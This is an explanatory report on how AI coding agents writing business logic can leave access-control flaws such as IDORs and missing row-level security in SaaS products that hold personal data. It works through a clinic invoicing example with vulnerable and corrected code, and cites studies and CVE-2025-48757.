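# Risks of letting AI coding agents write business logic in SaaS products that handle personal data

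## How a SaaS product handles personal data, and what coding agents now write in it

Software as a service (SaaS) means one hosted application that many customers use over the web. Payroll, school registers, hotel bookings and medical appointments run on SaaS products, so their providers hold a lot of personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names and addresses, as well as any appointment time or unpaid bill that someone can link to a person.

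AI coding agents now write much of the code in SaaS products that handle personal data. A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a repository (the folder holding a program's files and their history), edits files, and runs code and tests with little human direction. Agents write code where mistakes are harmless, such as the colour of a button, but they also write business logic, which is the code that carries out the product's rules, such as who may view, change, export or delete a record. A mistake in business logic can expose one person's records to another even when every screen looks right.

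Discussions of "insecure AI code" tend to conflate flaws in generated code, flaws in shipped products, and exposed data. Review may catch a flaw in generated code before it reaches customers. A flaw in a shipped product is already in the software customers use, though perhaps nobody has found it yet. Data is exposed when somebody's records have reached a person with no right to them. Researchers can count flaws in generated code fairly easily in a laboratory, but exposures are much harder to count because someone has to notice them and then admit to them.

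### One request, from browser to database and back

A scheduling and billing product for clinics might have a few hundred subscribers. Each clinic is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation whose data must be kept separate from that of the others in the same application. Tenants' data is still usually stored together. Many SaaS products keep all tenants' invoices in one database table, with a row for each invoice and a column that records which tenant it belongs to.

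A receptionist at clinic 7 clicks on invoice 1042. The frontend, the part of the product that runs in the browser, sends a request to the company's server: `GET /api/invoices/1042`. GET is the web's method for reading something, and the rest is an address. An endpoint is one combination of method and address, together with the code that answers it. A product like this may have hundreds of endpoints, such as those for booking an appointment, correcting a phone number or refunding a payment. The browser also sends a token with the request, a long random string that the server issued when the receptionist logged in.

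The server first authenticates the request, which means establishing who is making it. The code looks up the token and finds the receptionist's account, which belongs to clinic 7. Web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build servers, commonly include tools for authentication, and a developer can often turn it on for many endpoints at once.

The next step is authorization, which means deciding whether that person may perform this action on this record. Here, the receptionist's role must permit reading invoices, and invoice 1042 must belong to clinic 7. The second condition is tested by the ownership check, which determines whether a requested record belongs to the caller or the caller's tenant. A framework can provide a place for that check, but someone still has to write the rule, because it depends on what an invoice is in this product and who the company wants to see it.

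The server then queries the database, typically in SQL, the standard language for the purpose. A developer can build the ownership check into the query itself:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices
WHERE id = 1042 AND clinic_id = 7;
```

The invoice number, 1042, comes from the address the browser sent. The clinic number, 7, has to come from the account the server has just looked up, because a user can change the address and any form field. If the invoice belongs to another clinic, the database finds no matching row and returns nothing.

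Many databases can also enforce the separation through row-level security, which uses rules inside the database to restrict the rows each user can read or write. With a suitable rule, a query that lacked the `clinic_id` condition would still return only clinic 7's invoices. In some products, the browser queries the database directly, with little or no server code in between, so these rules must handle most of the authorization.

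The server then converts the row to a structured text format and sends it to the browser, where the frontend draws the page. The whole response reaches the receptionist's computer, including fields the page never displays, and anyone using that computer can read them with the browser's built-in tools. Hiding a button in the frontend does not enforce authorization, because a person can still send the same request by hand.

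The clinic product needs many other rules. Patients may see only their own invoices. Only a practice manager may issue refunds. A clinic that cancels its subscription may export its records, after which the company must delete them. The company chose these rules, so nobody could derive them from general knowledge of programming, and it may have recorded some of them only in the existing code.

### What an agent does when a developer asks for a feature

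A developer at the company might ask a coding agent to let patients download their invoices as PDFs. A language model on its own can only turn text into more text, so the agent uses tools to work with the repository. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set as dedicated tools for reading and editing code, plus the ability to run arbitrary commands. The output of each tool is added to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step.

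The agent searches for files that mention invoices and reads them. It drafts a plan, often a short list that the developer can correct. It then edits the code, adding a new endpoint on the server, a download button in the frontend, and perhaps a new database column and a few tests. It builds the program and runs the tests. Any error messages go back into its context, and it edits the code again. When the tests pass, the agent submits its changes as a pull request, which someone can inspect before merging it into the main code.

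This loop is good at removing mistakes that produce an error, but much weaker on those that don't, such as a missing ownership check on an invoice endpoint. A test that logs in as a patient and downloads that patient's own invoice will pass with or without the check. Only a test in which a patient requests somebody else's invoice would reveal that the check is missing, and that test exists only if a person or the agent thought to write it.

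### Completion, reviewed changes and vibe coding

How much this matters depends on what people do with the agent's output, and working habits differ widely.

In code completion, the older practice, a developer starts a function and the tool suggests the rest. The developer accepts or rejects a few lines at a time and still designs the code. A suggestion for the invoice endpoint might omit the ownership check, but the developer has just decided what the endpoint is for and is looking at its code.

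An agent can carry out a whole task across several files and then propose the changes for a developer to review. Review is then the main human contribution to the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, including coding activity, task tickets and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different dates, the two economists could compare those that had adopted with those that had not yet. Agents raised coding productivity, but review held back part of the gain: reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Liffen and Holleran (2026), in *Beyond code generation*, a GitHub guide to working with agents, start from a similar complaint, that writing code got faster while the work around it did not.

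Those findings suggest that reviewers are still doing their job, but slowly. Sun and colleagues are more pessimistic and say developers hand over entire tasks and review the changes less and less often, though they offer this as background and did not measure it. Both may be true. A team with far more changes to read could well skim those that look routine, such as an endpoint that returns an invoice by its number, and spend longer on the rest.

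A vibe-coded application is one that an AI agent has written almost wholly from plain-language requests, with little human review. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, set a measurable threshold for this. They searched public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, for traces of two agents: Claude Code, which developers mostly run from a command line, and Lovable, a website that builds applications from a description. They kept a project only if an AI had authored its first commit (a saved set of changes) and at least 90% of both its commits and its lines of code. Projects below that threshold still contained significant human-written logic. Of the 9,041 applications that remained, 96% were web applications, and about 11% of those were live on the public internet.

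The threshold relies on signatures that agents leave in a project's history, so it misses agents that leave none. It does not measure how carefully a person read the code before saving it. It also covers only open-source projects, whereas most commercial SaaS code is private. Still, the category is large. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's own report of more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

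Results from reviewed changes may not carry over to vibe coding. An agent adding a feature to the clinic product works within someone else's design, but one building the whole product from a paragraph of instructions also chooses the architecture, including whether the browser accesses the database directly and where the boundary between tenants lies. The person who wrote the instructions may not know that these decisions had to be made.

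### How much of the code agents write

The best figures on ordinary developers come from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reports that 90% of professional developers were using coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, including AI ones, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. It ran the survey in eight languages and weighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products.

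Developers can use an agent every day and still write most of their code by hand, so the share of code that agents write is more telling than how often developers use them. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports survey estimates of that share. Respondents picked a percentage band for how much of the code they produced for work in the previous month was fully generated by agents, how much they wrote with some AI assistance, and how much they wrote with none. The averages were about 47%, 38% and 27%, respectively.

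These shares add up to 112%, because JetBrains took the midpoint of each band and respondents' estimates did not have to sum to 100. Scaling them to total 100% would put the agents' share nearer 42%. That share is also self-reported, and people may not remember last month's code very accurately. It varied widely among developers. About 22% said agents generated over 80% of their code, and one in five wrote nothing without AI help. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents generate nearly all their code.

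Developers who work mainly in JavaScript, TypeScript or Go are probably the most relevant group for SaaS, because all three languages are common on servers and the first two are the usual languages of browser frontends. The agent-written share of their code averaged 54–55%, the highest for any main programming language in the JetBrains data. JetBrains did not ask what the code was for, so the figure does not show how much of it was business logic.

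Some large technology companies report higher shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% in autumn 2025 and 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Sun and colleagues attribute that 75% to agents, but Pichai's term "AI-generated" could also include code completions, although he did call the company's way of working "truly agentic". Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, says Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools and employ unusually skilled staff, so a firm that makes clinic software should not expect to match them.

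The share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40%, or about 110 million, in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). The increase is clear, although a first draft is a looser standard than JetBrains' "fully generated", and GitHub's figures cover a much broader population that includes hobby projects as well as commercial ones.

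### Names for the flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its rules forbid. Security researchers classify vulnerabilities using two reference lists, and most studies of AI-written code use one of them.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue that gives each type of software flaw a number, such as CWE-89 for SQL injection. The types are narrow enough that researchers can write a separate attack for each one, as Sun and colleagues did for seven CWE classes in their web experiments. The OWASP Top 10, published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project foundation, groups many CWE numbers into ten broad categories of risk to web applications. It is mainly a guide to priorities, and broken access control has ranked first since the 2021 edition.

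Injection is a flaw in which a program treats a user's input as part of a command. Suppose the clinic product has a search box for patients' names, and the server builds its SQL query by pasting in whatever the user typed. A user who types a fragment of SQL can change the query and may get back the whole patient table. The standard fix is to send the query and the user's text to the database separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

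Static analysers, which search source code for known flaw patterns without running it, are well suited to finding pasted-together queries because these have a recognisable shape. To learn whether generated code holds up in practice, researchers run it. They test whether it works, then attack it, and report a secure-pass rate, which is the share of all attempts that both work as specified and withstand the security tests. If an agent makes 100 attempts at an endpoint, 80 of them work and 50 of those 80 survive the attacks, the secure-pass rate is 50%. Those 50 may still have flaws that the attacks didn't test for.

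Broken access control covers flaws in which authorization is missing or wrong. In the clinic product, examples would include a receptionist who can issue refunds, or a former employee whose account still opens the diary. Security researchers call a missing ownership check an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, when it lets a user bring up another clinic's invoice by changing the number in the address. Unlike a pasted-together query, an IDOR involves no line of code that looks suspicious. The endpoint reads the invoice number, fetches the invoice and returns it, as the developer asked.

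## How a missing access check in server code exposes other people's records

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding access flaws in source code, writes an access rule as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when user u may act on record r and false otherwise. For the clinic product, this relation amounts to a huge table with a row for each account, a column for each invoice, and a yes or no in every cell. The column for invoice 1042 has a yes for a receptionist at clinic 7 but a no for one at clinic 12. Users are often allowed to read records they can't change, so the product needs a separate table for each action.

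No company writes these tables out. It has a policy, some of which exists only in people's heads, and it has code that allows or refuses each request. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the flaw as a mismatch between the two. Let Q be all the requests anyone could send to an application W, P the intended policy, and P_impl what the code does. Then the application has broken access control if this set contains even one request:

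Vuln(W) = { q in Q : P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow }

The opposite mismatch, where the code refuses a request that the policy allows, is usually just a nuisance, and users report it quickly. A receptionist who cannot open an invoice calls support, but one who could open another clinic's invoice won't report it if they never try. Developers therefore hear about code that is too strict through ordinary use, while code that is too lax stays unfixed.

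### The invoice endpoint, with and without the check

Here is an endpoint of the kind a coding agent might write for the clinic product, in Python:

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
        [invoice_id])
```

The first line links the function to its address. The second runs the login check, which rejects any request without a valid token. The rest fetches the invoice whose number appears in the address. The question mark is a placeholder for that number, which protects the query from SQL injection.

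Suppose the receptionist at clinic 7 changes the invoice number in the address from 1042 to 1043, which belongs to clinic 12. The token is valid, so the login check passes. The database finds invoice 1043, and the server sends back a stranger's name, treatment and unpaid balance. No step fails, and the request looks like any other in the server's log.

The corrected query has one more condition:

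```python
    return db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND clinic_id = ?",
        [invoice_id, current_user.clinic_id])
```

The clinic number comes from the caller's account, so a request for invoice 1043 now returns nothing. This check is enough if only staff who may read all of their clinic's invoices can log in. If patients can log in too, each of them can still read every invoice at their clinic, so the code also needs a condition on `patient_id` for patient accounts.

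MITRE's *CWE-639*, the entry for this flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration, gives a very similar example. A web page lists a user's own invoices, and the server fetches whichever one they pick, using a query that is safe from injection. The developer assumed that the invoice number could only come from the list, but an attacker can skip the page and send any number. Putting the number somewhere less visible than the web address doesn't help much. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, describes attackers changing identifiers in form fields, cookies and the structured data that a browser sends.

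### Variants on the clinic's other endpoints

In the simplest case, an endpoint has no access check at all. If an agent adds `/api/invoices/export` for the clinic's accountant but leaves out the `@login_required` line, anyone on the internet who finds the address can download the file. In iTnews' *AI coding threatens to make common security flaw more prevalent*, Sam Shute, technical director of the security firm Bastion, attributes the 2022 breach at the Australian telecoms company Optus to an endpoint with insufficient or no authentication. That flaw dated from 2018, before coding agents existed.

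If the endpoint checks that a user is logged in but not that they own the record, it has the IDOR shown above. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found one in McHire, an AI hiring system that McDonald's uses. They could read other applicants' chats by lowering a number in a request, and according to iTnews, the details of more than 64 million applicants were potentially accessible. Consecutive numbers make this flaw much worse because a short script can try them all. CISA therefore recommends long random identifiers, but warns against using them as a security measure. They are hard to guess, but one can still appear in a forwarded link or a log file, and the endpoint will return the record to whoever sends it.

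Lists, searches and exports can go wrong without any tampering. Suppose the search box for patients runs this query:

```sql
SELECT name, phone, next_appointment
FROM patients WHERE name LIKE ?;
```

If a patient search query has no condition on `clinic_id`, a receptionist who types "Kowalski" gets the Kowalskis of every clinic on the system. A search for a single letter might return most of the patient table. A developer trying the feature out is unlikely to notice if the test database contains only one clinic, because the results will be correct. In a related mistake, a user selects ten invoices to download, and the code checks only that the first belongs to their clinic before fetching all ten.

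Sometimes the code checks only a user's role when the rule was about a particular person. The clinic's policy might be that the physiotherapist treating a patient may read that patient's notes. If the code tests only whether the caller's role is "physiotherapist", every physiotherapist at the clinic can read every patient's notes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) lists this among the recurring errors of language models that write access rules, where a sentence about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule that admits any nurse. Reviewers can easily miss the mistake because the code contains a check that mentions the right profession.

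A role check can also verify the caller's permission correctly but fail to limit which records the caller can access. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found a serious case in a commerce platform. The code verified that staff had permission to manage customers before letting them edit a customer's details, but it then looked up the account to edit among all users, including administrators. A staff member could therefore replace an administrator's email address with their own, request a password reset and take over the account.

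In another variant, ordinary users can call a function meant for administrators. Only a practice manager may issue refunds, so the frontend hides the refund button from everyone else. A receptionist can still send `POST /api/invoices/1042/refund` by hand (POST is the web's method for submitting something). The invoice belongs to the right clinic, so the request passes the ownership check, and if the endpoint has no role check, the refund goes through. Security researchers call this vertical escalation because the user gains powers above their level, while reading a peer's records is horizontal escalation. If the exposed function creates accounts, vertical escalation can expose a great deal of personal data. According to iTnews, attackers used broken access controls in Confluence Server, a workplace wiki product, to create new administrator accounts for themselves.

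Finally, an update may accept fields that the user has no right to set. The clinic product lets people change their own phone number:

```python
@app.patch("/api/me")
@login_required
def update_profile():
    db.update("users", id=current_user.id,
              values=request.json)
```

This code updates only the caller's own account, so it has a partial ownership check. But `request.json` contains everything the browser sent, and the function copies all of it into the database. The form on the screen has a box for the phone number, but a user who writes the request by hand can add `"role": "practice_manager"` or `"clinic_id": 12`. Changing the clinic ID moves the account into clinic 12, and the corrected invoice query, working as intended, then returns that clinic's invoices. The remedy is a short list of the fields that each kind of user may change, which again has to come from the company's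 policy.

### Checks that are present but do not protect the record

Several of these variants contain a check, so counting only missing checks would understate the problem. According to Yang and colleagues, a check must apply to the logged-in user and to the record the code is about to use, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the action. It must meet these requirements on every path through the code, before a change takes effect or data leaves the server.

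They then searched 57 popular open-source applications with FLINT, a tool that combines a language model with a program that verifies each check the model points to. They counted a flaw only if nobody had publicly reported it and they could exploit it on their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges the endpoint accepts. They found 112 such flaws in 44 of the applications. The table gives their counts by type, with an invented example of each from the clinic product.

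| What is wrong | How it might look in the clinic product | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| The check concerns a different record | The code checks the invoice in the address, then refunds a payment named elsewhere in the request | 41 |
| There is no check on the record | The code returns any invoice by its number | 40 |
| The request names the person to check | The code compares the invoice's clinic with a clinic number that the browser sent | 12 |
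| A failed check does not stop the request | The code logs a warning and returns the invoice anyway | 9 |
| The check is too weak for the action | Permission to read an invoice is enough to change it | 5 |
| The check covers only part of a batch | The code checks one invoice and downloads ten | 4 |
| The request can rewrite the owner | An update accepts a new `clinic_id` | 1 |

A check on the wrong record was about as common as no check at all. In most of the 112 cases, the endpoint did check something. One instructive example comes from a business-intelligence platform where users hold personal access tokens that let their programs log in. Before deleting a token, the code used the platform's permission library to check whether the caller could delete a token with the caller's own user number and organisation. It never checked who owned the stored token, so every caller passed. Any logged-in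 user who learned the identifier of somebody else's token could delete it, even if it belonged to another tenant. The code used the right library, named the right action and raised an error on refusal, so a reviewer could easily have approved it.

Of the 112 flaws, 82 let an attacker read records, 17 change them, 9 delete them and 4 create them. Reading is the main concern for personal data and the hardest to notice, because it leaves the victim's record unchanged. These proportions partly reflect what FLINT is designed to find. It concentrates on requests that select a particular record and reports functions open to the wrong role separately, so the table is a poor guide to how often the refund mistake occurs. The applications include long-established projects such as Gitea and Grafana, which have many contributors and a large audience of programmers. These mistakes predate coding agents,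 which may make them more or less often than people do.

### Why this differs from injection

Duarte and colleagues illustrate the difference with two flawed functions in an invoice application, both behind the same login check. One pastes a user's search text into an SQL query, and the other returns any invoice by its number.

Pasting user input into a query is a mistake in any program, because the input can then change the query's structure. Experts can therefore write the rule once for each programming language and its libraries. They list the functions that read input from a request and the operations that must not receive it unchecked, and a static analyser searches for any path from those functions to those operations.

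The invoice function is wrong only because the company wants invoices kept private. The same code would be correct in a product where invoices are shared documents. Duarte and colleagues also describe a breach that depended on a product's own policy. In November 2025, a flaw in the API of OpenReview, a platform that runs peer review for academic conferences, revealed who had written, reviewed and overseen more than 10,000 papers submitted to one machine-learning conference. Some of those who obtained the names harassed reviewers or offered them bribes. Almost any other academic site shows authors' names publicly, but this conference had promised anonymity. A developer or an agent could not have learned from general rules about web programming that the names were confidential.

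Liu and colleagues observe that companies rarely document their access policy and that the source code is often its only real specification. A reviewer who suspects a missing check therefore often has only the suspect code to judge by. If nine invoice endpoints compare clinic numbers and the tenth does not, the tenth is probably a mistake, but it might be the one that the software company's own support staff use.

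A missing ownership check is also harder to detect than a pasted query, which is visible on the line where it happens. A developer can put the check in the endpoint, in a function that the endpoint calls, or in the code that registers addresses, several files away, so somebody reading the invoice function alone cannot be sure that it is unprotected. Duarte and colleagues tried two widely used static analysers on 30 published access flaws, and neither found any of them.

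CISA concludes that no simple library or security function can remove these flaws, because each use is unique. This is slightly too pessimistic for SaaS products. Almost every such product forbids one tenant from seeing another's data, and a `clinic_id` column on the invoices table is a strong hint from which a competent agent could guess that rule. The agent has far less evidence about rules within a tenant, such as whether receptionists may read clinical notes or only appointment times, or whether the manager of a company that owns three clinics may see the records of all three. Shute similarly told iTnews that AI lacks the business context to know whether information is for the person who submitted it, for internal staff or for everyone. He expects AI-assisted development to make IDORs more common, though this is an experienced tester's forecast rather than a measurement.

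### When the instructions do contain the rule

Ignorance of the access policy is only part of the problem, so writing the policy down would not fully solve it. Some companies keep access rules in files outside the application and use a separate program to evaluate them. One such program, Open Policy Agent, uses rules written in a language called Rego. In a related experiment, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, two engineers at Apple, measured how well a language model turns an English sentence about access into Rego.

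Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy took the sentences from a dataset that earlier researchers had assembled, keeping the 372 that had a labelled person or role, action and resource. They gave each one to Claude, Anthropic's model, in two ways. The baseline was a single prompt asking for valid Rego that refused access by default and stayed as close as possible to the sentence's meaning. The alternative was a pipeline that split the sentence into parts, such as who, what action and under what condition, checked those parts against a list of permitted terms, generated the code, and returned any errors to the model for correction.

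A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a request that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse. The single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the sentences and the pipeline for 50.3%. With the single prompt, the model returned no usable code for nearly four-fifths of the sentences, which a developer would notice. The more dangerous failures were among the 77 sentences for which both methods produced code.

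Five of those 77 had an ownership qualifier, such as "their own records". In three of the five, the baseline's code lacked the ownership condition, so the rule let people reach records that were not theirs. The baseline also omitted the status condition, such as "pending", in four of the nine sentences that had one. For five of the eight sentences that prohibited something, its code contained no active prohibition. The pipeline kept every ownership and status condition but omitted one prohibition. It searches for phrases such as "their own" and sends the code back if it finds no matching condition, which makes its ownership result less impressive than it looks.

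The 60% figure is far too uncertain to use as a rate. It is based on three failures in five, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. The baseline also resembles a coding agent only loosely, because it had one attempt and no access to a repository or test results. The missing prohibitions may matter less than the missing ownership conditions, because a policy that refuses by default will still refuse the forbidden action unless another rule allows it.

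Even so, the experiment shows that a model can drop an access rule it has been given. The sentence included the ownership rule and the model had been told to preserve the meaning, yet the code omitted the rule and still compiled. Testing was also a weak safeguard. Only three of the baseline's 77 policies failed the test that required a refusal, so at least two of the five with a missing prohibition must have passed it. A test that sends the wrong role won't detect a missing ownership check.

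### Small error rates across many endpoints

An agent that nearly always gets the check right can still leave a product exposed, because a product has many endpoints and an attacker needs only one. Let p be the chance that any given endpoint has an access flaw, and n the number of endpoints. If each endpoint is independent of the others, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one flaw is therefore:

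1 − (1 − p)^n

The applications in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark had a median of 220 endpoints, ranging from 17 to 999. The error rates below are hypothetical.

| Endpoints | At least one flaw, if p = 1% | At least one flaw, if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16% | 1.7% |
| 220 | 89% | 20% |
| 999 | over 99.99% | 63% |

An agent that was right 99 times in 100 would seem very reliable to the developer reviewing its work one endpoint at a time. Over 220 endpoints, it would leave 2.2 flaws on average. The error rate would have to fall to about one endpoint in 4,300 to bring the chance of even one flaw below 5%.

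The independence assumption is false because developers copy code from neighbouring endpoints, agents read those endpoints before writing new ones, and several endpoints may call the same faulty function. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that flaws cluster when they ran FLINT on 227 endpoints that were in the same files as 41 endpoints with known flaws. Of the 37 that FLINT ranked as most suspicious, 24 repeated the known flaw. Because of that ranking, the rate among the 37 doesn't represent neighbouring endpoints in general. The 24 repeats are about 11% of all 227 endpoints, and any repeats lower in the ranking would raise that share.

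When flaws cluster, a product is more likely to have none, but a flawed product has more of them. Suppose the 220 endpoints sit in 22 files of ten, and each file has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The chance of at least one flaw drops from 89% to 20%. The average is still 2.2 flawed endpoints per product, but any flawed product now has at least ten.

Real applications seem to lie between these extremes. Yang and colleagues found 112 flaws in 57 applications, an average of about two each. If the flaws had been distributed at random among equally vulnerable applications, about 86% of the applications would have had at least one. The actual share was 77%, and two applications, Strapi and JumpServer, had 22 flaws between them. The difference is modest, and variation in application size could explain it.

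A company can also send every query for tenant data through one function that adds the `clinic_id` condition. Developers then have to get the condition right once instead of 220 times, and make sure that no endpoint bypasses the function. A mistake in the function would expose every clinic's records, but the function is only a few lines long, so a person can read it carefully and test it with two clinics' accounts. Row-level security applies the same idea inside the database.

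## How databases that the browser queries directly leak personal data

In many applications that AI agents build, row-level security is the only authorization. The frontend queries a hosted database directly, so there is no server code where a developer could check ownership. The main supplier for this design is Supabase, which hosts open-source Postgres databases. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the AI application builder Lovable connects its projects to Supabase more often than to any other data store.

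The design saves a lot of work. Supabase generates a web interface, the Data API, that lets a browser read, add, change and delete rows. Once an agent has created an invoices table, the frontend can use it without the agent writing any endpoints.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says in Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* (May 2025) that developers can correctly set up direct access from the browser to the database, but that the odds of their doing so are "extremely low". The article compares the usual server to a postal worker who delivers each person's mail, and direct access to letting everyone wander around the post office. But a server needs computing power to check permissions, and Stamos recalls that working out which data each user could see took more computing power at Facebook than anything else.

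### One request without a server in the middle

Suppose an agent had built the clinic product this way. When the receptionist at clinic 7 clicks on invoice 1042, the frontend runs this line:

```js
supabase.from("invoices").select("*").eq("id", 1042)
```

Supabase's library turns the line into a web request, roughly `GET /rest/v1/invoices?id=eq.1042`, and the Data API turns the request into SQL. The request carries a public key, which every visitor's browser downloads as part of the frontend's code. If the receptionist has logged in, the request also carries a token that identifies their account. Postgres then runs the query under the `anon` role for visitors who haven't logged in and the `authenticated` role for those who have.

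Finding the public key in a website's code is therefore not a leak. Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner that works with its databases, describes limited access through this key as expected and says that safety depends on correct row-level security. Supabase also issues a `service_role` key, which belongs only on a server because it bypasses row-level security and lets anyone who copies it read every row. xyborg checked newly launched products with a scanning tool called SupaExplorer and found that some developers had put this key in the frontend too.

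A visitor can copy the address and the public key from the browser's built-in tools and write their own requests. Dropping `id=eq.1042` from the address asks for all the invoices. The agent may have written a more careful query:

```js
supabase.from("invoices").select("*")
  .eq("id", 1042).eq("clinic_id", 7)
```

This looks just like the corrected server query and returns the same result for the receptionist. On a server, the condition on `clinic_id` protects the record because users can't edit the server's code. In the browser, it only determines what the page requests, and a user can send a different request. Hiding a delete button doesn't protect the record either, because a user can send the delete request by hand and only the database can reject it.

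### The clinic's invoice table under different policies

Postgres controls access at two levels. A grant determines whether a role can use a table at all, and row-level security determines which rows it gets. For years, Supabase's default settings granted both browser roles permission to read, add, change and delete rows in every new table in the standard part of the database. An agent could create the clinic's invoice table like this:

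```sql
create table invoices (
  id bigint primary key,
  clinic_id bigint,
  patient_id bigint,
  treatment text,
  balance numeric
);
```

This is ordinary SQL, and it would be harmless behind a server that did its own checks. With row-level security switched off and Supabase's old grants in place, anyone with the public key could read or delete every clinic's invoices.

One more line switches row-level security on:

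```sql
alter table invoices enable row level security;
```

Postgres now returns no rows to either browser role, because no policy allows any. The data is safe, but the receptionist's invoice page is empty, which looks like a bug. Somebody has to write a policy, and this is the shortest one that fills the page again:

```sql
create policy "Staff can view invoices"
  on invoices for select
  using (true);
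```

Postgres returns each row for which the `using` condition is true. Here the condition is always true, so strangers can again read every row. The policy's name mentions staff, but the name has no effect on who gets access. A reviewer who checked only that row-level security was on and that a policy existed would miss the problem.

Adding the line `to authenticated` would limit the policy to logged-in users, but every one of them could still see every clinic's invoices. If patients can create their own accounts, a stranger may need only an email address to become a user.

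A correct policy has to connect the caller to a clinic:

```sql
create policy "Staff can view their clinic's invoices"
  on invoices for select
  to authenticated
  using (
    clinic_id in (
      select staff.clinic_id from staff
      where staff.user_id = auth.uid()
    )
  );
```

`auth.uid()` returns the account number from the login token. A user can't alter the token without invalidating it. Postgres looks up that account in a `staff` table, finds clinic 7, and returns only rows with that clinic number. The table below applies when both browser roles have permission to read the invoices table.

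| Setting | Stranger with the public key | Receptionist at clinic 12 | Receptionist at clinic 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level security off | All invoices | All invoices | All invoices |
| On, with no policy | None | None | None |
| Policy that is always true | All invoices | All invoices | All invoices |
| Always true, logged-in users only | None | All invoices | All invoices |
| Policy that checks the clinic | None | Clinic 12's invoices | Clinic 7's invoices |

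The correct policy depends on the `staff` table, which needs its own policies. Receptionists must be able to read their own row, or the lookup finds nothing, but not change it, because they could then move themselves to another clinic.

When a table has several ordinary policies for the same action, Postgres returns a row if any of them allows it. If an agent responds to a leak by adding the correct policy but leaves the old "Staff can view invoices" policy in place, the old policy still exposes the same rows.

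On the other hand, a correct policy covers every query a browser can send, including searches, lists and exports that nobody has written yet. The number of rules grows with the number of tables, which is usually much smaller than the number of endpoints. But if a policy is wrong, there is often no other check to block the request.

### Why row rules do not hide columns

Row-level security selects whole rows. Suppose the clinic has a public page listing its physiotherapists, with a name and a speciality for each. The `practitioners` table also holds their home addresses and bank details. The page is for everyone, so a policy that lets anyone read these rows seems right, and the frontend asks only for the two columns it displays:

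```js
supabase.from("practitioners").select("name, speciality")
```

A visitor who replaces the column names in the query with an asterisk also gets the addresses and bank details. No condition in the row policy can prevent this without also removing the physiotherapists from the page.

The developer can move the private columns to a separate table with a stricter policy, or grant the `anon` role permission to read only certain columns. The developer can also create a view, a saved query that behaves like a table, containing only names and specialities. But by default a Postgres view reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, so it can bypass the row policies that apply to the person using it.

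### CVE-2025-48757 and the dispute over Lovable's sites

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Lovable's competitor Replit, tested 1,645 applications from Lovable's public marketplace. He could read user data in 170 of them, or about 10%, because their row-level security was missing or inadequate. *CVE-2025-48757*, the entry on the flaw in Intruder's vulnerability tracker, attributes this to a failure to enforce secure default settings in users' projects.

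In April, Lovable told its users on X that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", according to Semafor. In the same thread, the company acknowledged that Supabase can expose data if nobody configures it properly.

MITRE published the flaw on 30 May 2025 as CVE-2025-48757 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public register of flaws in particular products. According to the original description, preserved in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an insufficient row-level security policy in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 let attackers read or write arbitrary database tables of the generated sites without logging in. The record gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. An assessment added the same day listed no known exploitation but rated the attack as easy to automate.

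The current version of *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is labeled "disputed". Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

Lovable is right that only the customer knows who should see the data. A forum may want its members' profiles to be public, and Lovable can't tell from the outside whether a publicly readable table is a mistake. That argument is much weaker when customers choose the product mainly because they don't need to understand the code. A clinic owner who asks for an invoicing website has not chosen to leave row-level security off, and may never have heard of it. The agent created the table and in effect decided who could read it. Legal responsibility is a separate question, and a supplier's terms of use don't settle it.

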